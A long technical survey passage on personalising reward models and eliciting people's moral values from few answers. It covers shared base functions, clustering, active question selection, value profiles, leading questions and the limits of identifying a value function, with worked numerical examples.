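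*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained reward model that turns each answer by a language model into 4,096 numbers. Giving each of 1,000 users a separate weight on every number would require about 4.1 million weights. LoRe instead uses eight base functions shared by all users. It needs 32,768 numbers to define these functions and eight weights per user, about 41,000 numbers in total. For a new user, LoRe keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the eight weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1.

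Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same structure in their method, PReF, but allow negative weights. They tested it on simulated users, each with two traits, such as liking short answers. A language model acting as judge chose the personalised text over the ordinary text in 77% of cases after 5 answers from a new user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

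They then tried it with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of texts so that the software could learn their weights, then compared 15 personalised texts with GPT-4o's default output. They preferred the personalised text 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is direct evidence from real people who gave few answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal weights. The volunteers might all have liked the same change of style, in which case they would have preferred texts made with one shared set of weights just as often. Giving each volunteer a text made with another volunteer's weights would have tested this.

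Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that the earlier methods produce a single best guess for each user, whether it rests on three answers or three hundred. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization, represents each user as a bell curve in a space of preferences. A network converts each answer into a bell curve, and the software combines these curves, giving narrower ones more weight, into one that narrows as answers come in. Each base function also has a bell curve in this space, and it gets more weight the closer its curve is to the user's.

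The method also makes cautious predictions when the user's base functions disagree. If the average advantage of an option is m and the base functions disagree about it with variance v, the predicted chance of choosing it is the S-shaped curve applied to

m / √(1 + πv/8)

With an average advantage of 1, the chance is 73% if there is no disagreement and 65% if the variance is 4. Compared with a reward model shared by all users, this method reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies on the PRISM data from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

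These are the results for new users, as the share of comparisons that each model predicted correctly:

| Method | Data | Answers from each new user | Model shared by all | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Simulated users, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe | Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | Simulated users, very diverse | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
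| Variational Reward Factorization | Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | PRISM | about 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The two papers used different language models and prepared the data differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Personal weights helped a lot with simulated users, whose differences the researchers had built in. With real people, the gain was 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points, except for LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM. When Lee and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM, it predicted 59.7% of new users' choices, slightly fewer than the shared model.

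Shenfeld and colleagues could not use PRISM's original answers because their method needs several people's opinions of the same pair of texts, and PRISM's participants had judged different texts. They added answers from language models playing the part of users. The method did well on that version, with a win rate of 77% after five answers, so this result is further evidence about simulated people.

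### Sorting people into a few groups

A simpler way to use other people's answers is to sort everyone into a few clusters and give each cluster one set of weights. A new person then has to give only enough answers to show which cluster fits. With five clusters, that takes at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, compared with 7.9 bits to classify five separate weights as low, medium or high.

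*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this with named values. The software learns one grounding for the whole society and several sets of weights, one for each cluster of people. It assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their choices, adjusts the weights and grounding to fit the new assignments, and repeats. Two measures guide the number of clusters. Representativeness is the average share of a person's comparisons that their cluster predicts correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so it is low when two clusters are nearly the same.

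They tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. In the first, 15 firefighters shared five sets of weights on professionalism and proximity. The software found four clusters in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, with a representativeness of 0.97. In the second, 28 drivers shared 14 sets of weights on achievement, safety and comfort. The software found four to six clusters, with a representativeness of 0.91, so about nine in ten comparisons were still correct after it merged the 14 sets into about five.

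The tests don't show that a few answers are enough, because each agent supplied a hundred comparisons on its overall preferences and a hundred more on each value before the main learning stage began. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more data for a new agent than methods that give each user a personal set of numbers. Real people also may not form clusters. Someone with a weight of 1.75 on fairness and 0.75 on loyalty has a 73% chance of reporting the friend who cheated. If the only clusters are the three candidates, the prediction for this person must be 82% or 50%, even after a thousand answers.

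### When the personal part adds nothing

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested directly whether personal weights improve predictions about real people. Their model has the base functions of LoRe but splits each user's weights into two parts:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

The shared part w̄ is the same for everyone, and δᵤ is user u's departure from it. After fitting both, researchers can set every δᵤ to zero and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Comparing the full model with some other non-personal model would be less informative, because the two might differ in other ways.

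On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 3 percentage points more comparisons correctly than the reward model it started from. All of this gain came from the shared part. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than another random user's weights.

The researchers also fitted the shared part to 140 Community Alignment users and then learned only the personal part for 60 new ones:

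| Answers from each new user | Shared part only | With personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Learning from five answers by each new user made the predictions slightly worse, by 1.2 ± 1.3 points, apparently because the personal part fitted noise. Learning from other people did help, since the original reward model scored 63.8% for these new users.

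Removing the software's penalty on personal differences didn't produce a gain, which suggests the problem wasn't that a heavy penalty had erased those differences. Restricting the test to the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each didn't produce a gain either.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect personal preferences that were known to exist. They created 60 artificial users who judged the same texts and often disagreed. One shared set of weights predicted 52% of their choices, barely better than guessing, while personal weights predicted 91%. In another test, they altered the numbers representing PRISM's texts so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

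These controls rule out the simplest kind of failure, but the planted preferences were easy to find. In the PRISM control, the software only had to identify which of two opposite groups a user belonged to, and the added signal was half as large as the typical difference between two texts. It could have missed preferences that were weaker or that divided people in more complicated ways. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences rather than someone else's.

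The study has other limits, most of which Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge. The main Community Alignment test covered 200 English-speaking users from a study of 15,000 people. All the results depend on one embedding model, which was trained to predict what people in general prefer and so may have discarded details on which individuals differ. The study's model of each user is also linear and uses the same weights for every topic, so somebody who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine would look indifferent to length.

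### The dispute over LoRe's figures

Eldagla and colleagues claim that a bug inflated LoRe's published accuracies. They say the released code stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, so every rejected answer reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model could then pick the preferred answer by punctuation alone. When they fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the original reward model. They cite private correspondence with LoRe's authors in support.

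The bug doesn't fully account for the published figures. Bose and colleagues reported 71% on PRISM, far below the 98% that Eldagla and colleagues got from the uncorrected code. If the shared model had used the same files, it should have benefited from the punctuation too, yet it scored only 61% for new users. The 71% is still doubtful, because Lee and colleagues got about 60% when they ran LoRe on PRISM, though they used a different language model. Until someone repeats the original experiment on corrected data, LoRe's PRISM result shouldn't count as evidence that four answers are enough.

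### What would reconcile the results

Apart from this figure, the findings may conflict less than they seem to. Personal weights can only help where people disagree, and most comparisons in these datasets may not divide them much. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten everyone leans the same way. The tenth divides people evenly, and each person has an advantage of 1 for one option or the other. An agent that knew everyone's weights perfectly would raise its accuracy on the tenth comparison from 50% to 73%. Over all ten, that is a gain of only

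0.1 × (0.73 − 0.50) = 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. Five random answers would include, on average, half of one such comparison. The agent would learn almost nothing about how this person differs from others, while chance errors in the remaining answers would still disturb its estimates.

This would explain why gains are large for simulated users, while in tests on real people Lee and colleagues found small gains and Eldagla and colleagues detected none. It also fits the small gain that Movva and colleagues got from learning individual preferences for paragraphs over lists. In the most diverse simulation, each simulated user follows one of ten reward models almost entirely, so users disagree far more often than real people do when choosing between two chatbot answers.

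A better test would ask many people the same questions, chosen because they divide opinion, and repeat some of the questions later. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the repeats would show how accurate any prediction could be. Researchers could then compare predictions from each person's own weights, the group average and a random other person's weights, using several embedding models and allowing weights to differ by topic. If people's own weights still predicted their answers no better than another person's weights did, the case for personal weights would be much weaker.

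The results on chatbot answers are only indirect evidence for an agent that learns moral values. The Moral Machine's dilemmas and the question about the friend who cheated set one value against another, so they are more likely to divide people than a choice between two explanations of the same fact. Named dimensions also make the task easier, because the agent needs to learn only the average weights and their covariances from the group, not the base functions. Another drawback of learned base functions is that software can rotate their axes without changing any prediction, and there is a proof that very few answers per person can reveal nothing about a metric that everyone shares.

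### People far from the average

An average that describes a group well can still describe some of its members badly. Lee and colleagues give the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model gives the two answers about the same score, so it satisfies neither user. If 95 users preferred the formal answer and five the casual one, the model would predict the preference correctly 95% of the time, but it would be wrong about the same five people every time.

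A prior taken from the group has the same effect when answers are few. In the group of students that is 80% loyalty-first, a fairness-first student has an 82% chance of reporting the friend. After this student has answered "report" once, the agent puts the chance of another report at only 43%, so it expects silence the next time. With equal priors it would have predicted 63%. After two such answers, the chance is 61% with the group prior and 71% with equal priors. The group prior reduces the number of answers needed on average, saving the typical student about three, but the unusual student has to give about one more.

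The cost is greater when the group appears nearly unanimous. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent gives a person's own 20 answers a share of only 17%. Suppose that reporting has an average advantage of −1 in this group and an advantage of +1 for one unusual member. If that person's answers alone would suggest the correct +1, the agent's estimate is still

0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × (−1) = −0.66

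It therefore predicts a 34% chance of reporting when the true chance is 73%. A normal distribution makes this error larger than necessary because it assigns almost no probability to a person being four standard deviations from the mean. With a thicker-tailed distribution, a consistent run of surprising answers outweighs the group's answers sooner.

Clustering can hide a minority in another way. Suppose two of the 28 drivers in the simulation lose their own cluster and join another cluster that gets an additional 30% of their comparisons wrong. Average representativeness falls by 0.02, so a designer looking only at the average might accept the merger. Reporting the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of people would reveal the problem.

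The choice of group also matters. Eldagla and colleagues used the shared weights they had learned from PRISM to predict choices in Community Alignment. These weights predicted 59.8% of choices correctly, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model and 70.5% for weights learned from Community Alignment itself. Other people's answers can therefore be worse than none if they come from the wrong people or the wrong kind of question. Even within a group, the people who answer most can dominate. Eldagla and colleagues' model counts every comparison equally, so a user with 250 comparisons influences the average ten times as much as one with 25. LoRe avoids this by averaging over each user's comparisons first.

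An agent can also show the person where an estimate comes from. If it tells a student that they probably put loyalty first, it should add that this is mostly a guess based on other students' answers, so the student knows to correct it if it is wrong.

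## Choosing what to ask

An agent that can ask only twenty questions should avoid questions whose answers it can already predict, and cases so evenly balanced that the person would answer almost at random. Both kinds of question have low expected information gain, which the agent can calculate before asking anything.

### Expected information gain

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. For each possible answer to a question, the agent works out how uncertain it would then be about the person's weights. It averages the results, counting likelier answers more, and subtracts the average from its present uncertainty. The difference is the expected information gain. A shorter calculation gives the same number:

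gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible.

For the question about the friend who cheated, the agent initially gives the answer "report" a 50% chance, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it knew which candidate was answering, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.69 bits each for the fairness-first and loyalty-first candidates and 1 bit for the even one, an average of 0.79. The expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 bits. The table compares this question with four others about reporting a cheat, first with equal priors and then after two "report" answers.

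| Case | Fairness and loyalty scores of reporting | Chance of "report" (fairness-first, loyalty-first, even) | Gain at the start | Gain after two "report" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend cheated | +1, −1 | 82%, 18%, 50% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| A stranger cheated | +1, 0 | 88%, 62%, 78% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| A stranger cheated your friend | +1, +1 | 92%, 92%, 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting a friend means handing over private messages | +1, −3 | 62%, 0.4%, 8% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
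| A friend's cheating cost someone a scholarship | +3, −1 | 99.6%, 38%, 92% | 0.32 | 0.10 |

If a stranger cheated, all three candidates would probably report it, so the agent would learn little from the answer. If a stranger cheated the person's friend, fairness and loyalty both favour reporting. Reporting then has an advantage of 2.5 for all three candidates, so the agent can't use the answer to tell them apart. The answer would be informative if the agent also considered people who care more about both values.

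The last two questions are equally informative at the start, but after two "report" answers, the one about private messages is twice as informative as the other. By then, the agent mostly needs to distinguish the fairness-first candidate from the even one. Those two candidates would answer the private messages question very differently, but both would almost certainly report the friend whose cheating cost someone a scholarship.

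Larger differences between the options also help. If the friend's case scored +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, the gain would rise from 0.21 to 0.61 bits. But scores are harder to trust in extreme cases, and a person's answer to one may be weak evidence of how they would answer everyday ones.

### Asking where the possible weights disagree

Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which Neil Houlsby and colleagues published in 2011, turns this calculation into a general procedure. The agent draws a few hundred sets of weights from its posterior. For each possible question, it computes the probability of each answer under each set of weights, then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected information gain. It asks the question with the largest expected gain, updates the posterior, and repeats.

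The name comes from the questions this method favours, where each plausible set of weights confidently predicts an answer but different sets predict different answers. A simpler rule is to ask the question whose answer the agent is least sure of, but this can select useless questions. If two options tie on every dimension, the agent gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, so the simpler rule ranks the question first. The question's information gain is zero, because the agent would be just as unsure of the answer if it knew the weights exactly.

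### When chosen questions lose their advantage

The agent uses its model to judge which questions look informative, so a wrong model can lead it to choose poor ones. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They chose questions in three ways: at random, by Bayesian disagreement, and by picking the comparison closest to a tie under the current best estimate. Most of the simulated people had random weights on 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. The researchers then checked how well the learned weights predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

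In one set of simulations, each simulated person's weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some dropped every feature except their most important one, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, Bayesian questioning often recovered well. Even after a complete switch, it overtook random questioning within twenty more answers on average. With ten features and a late change, both methods of choosing questions often did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse. The outdated answers still counted and also influenced which questions came next.

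In another set, the agent assumed a weighted sum but the person decided in some other way. Some people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to any patient over 50, whatever their exact age. For them, Bayesian questions were marginally better than random ones when there were many features, and similar or worse when there were few. Other people let features interact, or used features the agent couldn't see. The more they did so, the less accurate all the methods became, and the less it helped to choose questions. Someone who stays silent about a friend because the penalty is unfair is using a hidden feature.

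The third set tested random variation. When Keswani and colleagues added a random error to the advantage of one option over the other, Bayesian questions still did better than random ones, even with large errors. When they instead drew the person's weights afresh for every question, the benefit disappeared at almost every level of noise. One likely reason is that an agent can overcome an error of fixed typical size by asking about options that differ more. If the weights vary, doubling the difference between the options doubles the error as well as the advantage.

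The amount of noise may also explain part of this contrast. Each feature ran from 1 to 10, so noise of size 1 in the weights, as the researchers defined it, produces an error of about 4 in the advantage for a typical pair. Bayesian questions did well with a direct error of 2, half as much.

Choosing questions by information gain makes sense when the list of dimensions is short, a weighted sum fits reasonably well and the person's answers are fairly steady. Otherwise, random questions are about as good, and they are safer if someone may later want to fit a different kind of model to the answers. In these simulations, it was possible to recover from most changes with five features, but often not with ten.

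An agent rarely knows in advance whether these conditions hold. It can give the first few answers less weight, as Keswani and colleagues suggest, because people are often still working out what they think. It can also include some random questions to check its predictions, and repeat one or two questions to see how consistent the answers are, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) did with six dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. The simulations involved no real people, so the rule still needs a test in which some people answer chosen questions and others answer random ones.

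### Stopping early

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive questioning on real survey answers. Its software represents each person by a bell curve over 32 unnamed numbers. It asks the question it expects to reveal the most about the other answers it has to predict, which may not be the question that reveals the most about the person overall. For instance, an agent that only advises on coursework gains nothing from learning how much someone cares about hedonism. The software stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the gain at the start.

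The researchers replayed stored answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, from 848 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The software stopped after about eight of 131 questions on average. Those answers provided 93.5% of the improvement in prediction that a person's full set of answers would provide. On a second survey, about medicine, science, risk and general beliefs about the world, the software stopped after about eight of 33 questions, which provided 62.5% of the improvement from a full set.

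On the World Values Survey, a standard adaptive test achieved at most 42.2% of the improvement from asking the full questionnaire. Apart from how it chose questions, that test was also limited by describing each person with a single number. The lead over the standard test was 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which implies that the full questionnaire improved predictions by only about 3 points, if both shares refer to the same total. Replayed answers also can't show how people react to a live interview, where earlier questions may affect later answers.

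### Letting a language model phrase the questions

A list of score differences has to be turned into a question before a person can answer it. OPEN, the method in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), uses a Bayesian design to choose the question and a language model to write it. The language model first proposes ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article is about science, and ranks them. The ranking sets the prior, which is wider for features ranked as more important. The Bayesian part then searches all pairs of options with two features each and picks the pair with the largest expected information gain. The language model writes this pair as a question with examples, and OPEN uses the answer to update the weights.

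Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news recommendation, with about forty people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The researchers measured how much and how quickly predictions of these choices improved. OPEN's questions led to more improvement than pairwise questions the language model chose by itself. The phrasing mattered too, since predictions were much worse when participants had to interpret the bare feature lists, which left one of them "thoroughly confused".

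With the same questions and answers, OPEN's weighted sum also improved its predictions more than a language model predicting from the conversation did. This result is weaker because each method was scored on improvement from its own starting point, so one that started with poor predictions had more room to gain. The language model was GPT-4, and current models may do better at both tasks.

OPEN has not had a comparable test on moral questions, where phrasing carries more risk. If the Bayesian part specifies +1 on fairness and −1 on loyalty, the language model might write "turn in your friend" or "tell the truth about what your friend did", and the same person could answer differently depending on which phrase it used. A sensible precaution is to run the finished question through the scorer and update on the scores it receives, not the ones specified.

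### A dialogue about reasons

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) replaces most of the comparisons with conversation. Its system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, first groups examples of behaviour by similarity and shows the person one from each group. The person says whether each example fits a value, such as respect, and why. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others they could consider, and the person responds. If this changes their view, they can revise their answers. Next, the system asks about the example that is hardest for the language model to classify. The language model then judges new cases with the entire conversation in its prompt, without calculating any weights.

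In the first study, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for a character that picks apples in a simple simulated orchard shared with others. In the second, nine people judged Moral Machine dilemmas about driverless cars. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 cases, some of which the researchers used to test the predictions. In the respect study, they averaged accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%.

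| Method | Examples from each person | Respect | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, no dialogue | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everybody | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue did better than explained examples alone in both studies, although the second study was very small and its result was only borderline significant. For respect, the dialogue with four examples also did better than a neural network with thirty. Participants' ideas of respect differed widely. They used 12 features in total, and only two participants used the same set.

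For driverless cars, thirty plain labels gave much better predictions than the dialogue. Participants also took only 12 minutes to label all 50 cases, compared with about 18 for the dialogue. The neural network received a list of 26 numbers describing each dilemma, so it started with the features already defined. This suggests that dialogue is most useful when nobody has yet worked out which features matter. The language model was GPT-3.5, so a current one might narrow the gap.

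### Value profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) represent a person by a short description of their values, such as a strong belief in individual liberty. One language model writes the description from some of the person's ratings. A second, which the researchers trained for the task, predicts the person's other ratings from the description.

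The researchers compared profiles with other descriptions of a person by measuring usable information. They trained one model to predict ratings with the description and another without it, then measured how much the description reduced prediction error on new people. Raw examples of a person's ratings contained the most information, and profiles kept over 70% of it on the four largest of six datasets. Demographic details, such as age and religion, usually added little. The one exception was a survey of political opinions, where they contained more information than the profiles because party allegiance predicted so many answers.

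The 70% figure doesn't show what a profile can do with very few answers, because each profile drew on about 20 to 200 ratings on average, depending on the dataset. In one of the four datasets, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so the "raters" were not people. The figure also depends on the model that writes the profile. Profiles written by two smaller models didn't significantly help predict how people rate toxic language.

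A profile is easier to check and correct than a list of two hundred ratings, which may justify losing some information. But Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several profiles can fit the same ratings, and that the language model may pick one arbitrarily. Someone who never reports friends might get the profile "puts loyalty first" or "distrusts official punishment", and could reasonably object to being given the wrong one.

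### What a choice, a rating and a reason reveal

A choice shows only which way the person leans, and a forced choice doesn't show when they can't decide. In the case of the stranger who cheated, all three candidates lean towards reporting, so the agent gains only 0.05 bits from a choice. It would gain about 0.09 bits if the person rated how much better reporting is, assuming the ratings had the same random error as in the logistic choice model and everyone used the scale the same way.

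Asking for a person's reason can be informative even when their choice is not. Almost everyone would report the stranger who cheated their friend, so the choice gives no information about the three candidates. Suppose people name a value as their reason in proportion to how much it adds to the total. The fairness-first candidate would then say "because it's unfair" 80% of the time, the even one 50% and the loyalty-first one 20%. The reason gives 0.19 bits of information, nearly as much as the choice about the friend who cheated.

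However, people may not know their own reasons. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices of articles poorly. This may be partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more important one feature is than another.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested what reasons add to people's answers to moral questions. The researchers gave 450 people 20 moral dilemmas each and did not use earlier answers to choose later dilemmas. A language model had already found ten named dimensions for the dilemmas, including moral integrity, tradition and privacy. In two of the three conditions, participants made each choice and then saw three statements about what it implied they cared about. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and the other could change it on a five-point scale. The software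 used this feedback to adjust the prior means of the person's weights.

Confirming or removing statements raised prediction accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over the choices alone, and the five-point scale raised it by 2.3. The feedback helped most after the first few choices. In a parallel study of films with 449 people, the five-point scale raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while confirming or removing statements did not raise it.

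In all of these groups, participants preferred the summary of their values that included their feedback, even where the feedback had not improved the predictions. A person's approval of their own profile is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate. An agent with few answers can probably make the best use of reasons by asking for one after each of the first few choices and letting it shift the weights moderately.

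### Leading questions

Leading questions can also make an agent infer values the person doesn't hold. Suppose an agent asks the even candidate, "So fairness matters more to you than loyalty?", and the person politely agrees. If the agent treats this like a "report" answer, two such replies leave it 70% sure that the person is fairness-first. If it had suggested loyalty both times, it would have been 70% sure that the person was loyalty-first.

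There is some evidence that people's views change in this way. Seven of the 21 participants in the study of respect went back to revise their answers. In interviews, several said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit because they think people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences by reflecting on them. On that view, a person's first answer deserves no special weight, and an answer given after considering more sides of the question is better.

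But their accuracy figures can't separate reflection from influence. Participants labeled the test cases after the dialogue, so a system that had talked them into a new definition of respect would have predicted their labels well. The study by Wojtowicz and colleagues has a similar problem, because participants saw statements about their earlier choices before making the later choices used to test accuracy.

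A better test would have people label cases before the dialogue, right after it and again some weeks later. The system would also choose at random which consideration to raise first with each person. If people ended up with similar definitions whichever consideration came first, the dialogue would have helped them reflect. If their definitions moved towards the consideration they heard first, the system would mostly be learning its own suggestions.

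Explaining the purpose of a question could also influence the answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a design suited to studying this. Participants teach a robot to carry coffee, and each answers questions with and without explanations. The robot chooses the questions using either an informed or an uninformed prior. Varying both separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of a better question.

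Until such tests exist for moral dialogues, an agent can reduce the risk by asking for the choice first, then for the reason in the person's own words, and then offering suggestions. It should store the answers from before and after the suggestions separately, because both are informative. For example, someone might say they would report a friend, then change their mind after the agent mentions loyalty.

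## Finding what the answers leave undetermined

An agent could not learn everything about a person's values from even millions of questions of the same kind, all answered exactly as the logistic choice model predicts, because different personal value functions can give every answer the same probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same result in the task at hand, such as picking the best option.

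### The zero point

Adding the same number to the value of every option does not change any answer, because the formula uses only the differences between values. If reporting the friend who cheated has a value of 1.5 and silence has a value of 0, then 101.5 and 100 fit the answers equally well, and so do −0.5 and −2. The agent knows that the person prefers reporting, but not whether they think reporting is good or just less bad than silence. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measurement.

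The missing zero matters more when plans differ in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal and loses 1 point per step. If each step earned 1 point instead, comparisons between stretches of equal length would come out the same, but the best plan would be never to reach the goal. In the paper's grid experiments, the standard method failed badly until the researchers added a workaround. An agent inferring a person's values can avoid the problem by asking them to compare plans of different lengths, where a constant added to every step doesn't cancel, or by asking whether an option is acceptable at all.

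### Scale and consistency

The answers also can't separate the size of the weights from the temperature, which sets the size of a person's random errors in some versions of the logistic choice model. Someone with weights of (2, 0.5) and a temperature of 1 has the same chance of giving each answer as someone with weights of (4, 1) and a temperature of 2, who cares twice as much about both values but makes random errors twice as large. The plain formula fixes the temperature at 1, so a weight of 2 means 2 relative to the size of this person's random errors.

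Repeating questions can't separate the weights from the temperature, because repeats show how likely each answer is, and that likelihood depends only on the weights divided by the temperature. The agent needs a measure from outside the list, such as how much time the person would give up to get the better option. Without one, if a woman's fairness weight is larger than her brother's, the agent can't conclude that she cares more about fairness, since she may just have answered more carefully.

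### When answers reveal only an order

Someone who never makes a mistake reveals less about their values than someone who sometimes does. If a person always picks the better option, however small its advantage, their answers about outcomes show only how they rank those outcomes. Economists call a value function ordinal if it captures only the ranking, and cardinal if it also captures the relative sizes of the gaps in value between outcomes.

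Knox and colleagues prove that knowing how a person ranks outcomes isn't enough to determine the best choice when outcomes are uncertain. In a version of their example about the friend who cheated, a student considers talking to the friend in private, which is equally likely to end in a confession or a lasting quarrel. Silence has a value of 0 and a quarrel −10. If a confession is worth 11, talking has an average value of 0.5 and is better than silence. If a confession is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and silence is better. The student prefers a confession to silence and silence to a quarrel in both cases, so even error-free answers that rank the three outcomes can't show whether the student should talk to the friend.

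In theory, random errors solve the problem, because people make fewer of them when the gap is large, so the error rate indicates the gap's size. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with logistic errors determine more about the value function than comparisons without errors, but they add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. In the example, the student would choose silence over a confession about once in 8,000 answers if a confession were worth 9, and once in 60,000 if it were worth 11. Nobody will answer that many questions, and a few slips of the finger would hide the difference.

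Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection to reward models. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Since close to 100% of people choose the better option in both cases, the logistic formula treats the two improvements as equally important. They therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better of two answers, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a squared error 56% smaller than a model trained on choices, although testing on amounts favours the model trained on them.

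Money doesn't measure moral values well, because richer people can offer more and many people would refuse to put a price on loyalty. The agent can instead ask whether the student would take the gamble of talking to the friend, given an even chance of a confession or a quarrel. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the value of every outcome, apart from the zero point and the scale.

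Named dimensions partly solve the problem. Since the scores already have meaningful sizes, the order of enough different options determines the ratios of the weights, and the agent can use those to calculate the gaps in value between options. But this assumes that a weighted sum is the right form. Cubing every total would leave the order of guaranteed outcomes unchanged, yet it could change which risks are worth taking.

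### Dimensions that move together

Suppose that in every question so far, each point of fairness gained has cost exactly one point of loyalty. A person with weights of 2 on fairness and 0.5 on loyalty then gives the same answers as one with weights of 5 and 3.5. The difference shows only when the trade changes, for instance if the person could give a struggling friend a place on a course ahead of someone higher on the waiting list:

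| Option | Fairness and loyalty scores | Chance with weights (2, 0.5) | Chance with weights (5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a friend who cheated | +1, −1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Report a close friend for serious cheating | +2, −2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Give a friend the place | −1, +2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

For the place on the course, the advantage is −2 + 1 = −1 with the first pair of weights and −5 + 7 = 2 with the second. The answers determine only that the weight on fairness exceeds the weight on loyalty by 1.5, so any pair with that difference fits them equally well.

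The three candidates hid this problem because each one's weights add up to 2.5, and (2, 0.5) is the only pair with that sum and the right difference. A normal prior also hides it. With a prior mean of 1.25 on both weights and equal standard deviations, the agent's estimate approaches (2, 0.5) as answers accumulate, even if the true weights are (5, 3.5). The agent would then estimate about a 29% chance that the person gives the friend the place, when the true chance is 88%.

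Dilemmas make this more likely. They are informative because they set one value against another, but if every dilemma is evenly balanced between fairness and loyalty, the answers cannot show how much the person cares about the two combined.

The problem also occurs in data that nobody designed. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together in the Shanghai road simulation, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that their software matched every simulated driver's routes exactly in all ten runs, even when its weights were wrong. Its mistakes appeared only when it compared random routes, most of which the driver would never take. The wrong weights did no harm in planning these drivers' trips, but they could mislead an agent that had to rank two bad detours or plan for an electric car, whose energy use depends on speed differently.

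### Checking the questions in advance

The agent can find this problem before anyone answers by writing the score differences as a matrix, with a row for each question and a column for each dimension. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent combinations of weights that the questions can inform. Ten questions that all have differences of (+1, −1) give a matrix of rank 1, so they can't determine two weights.

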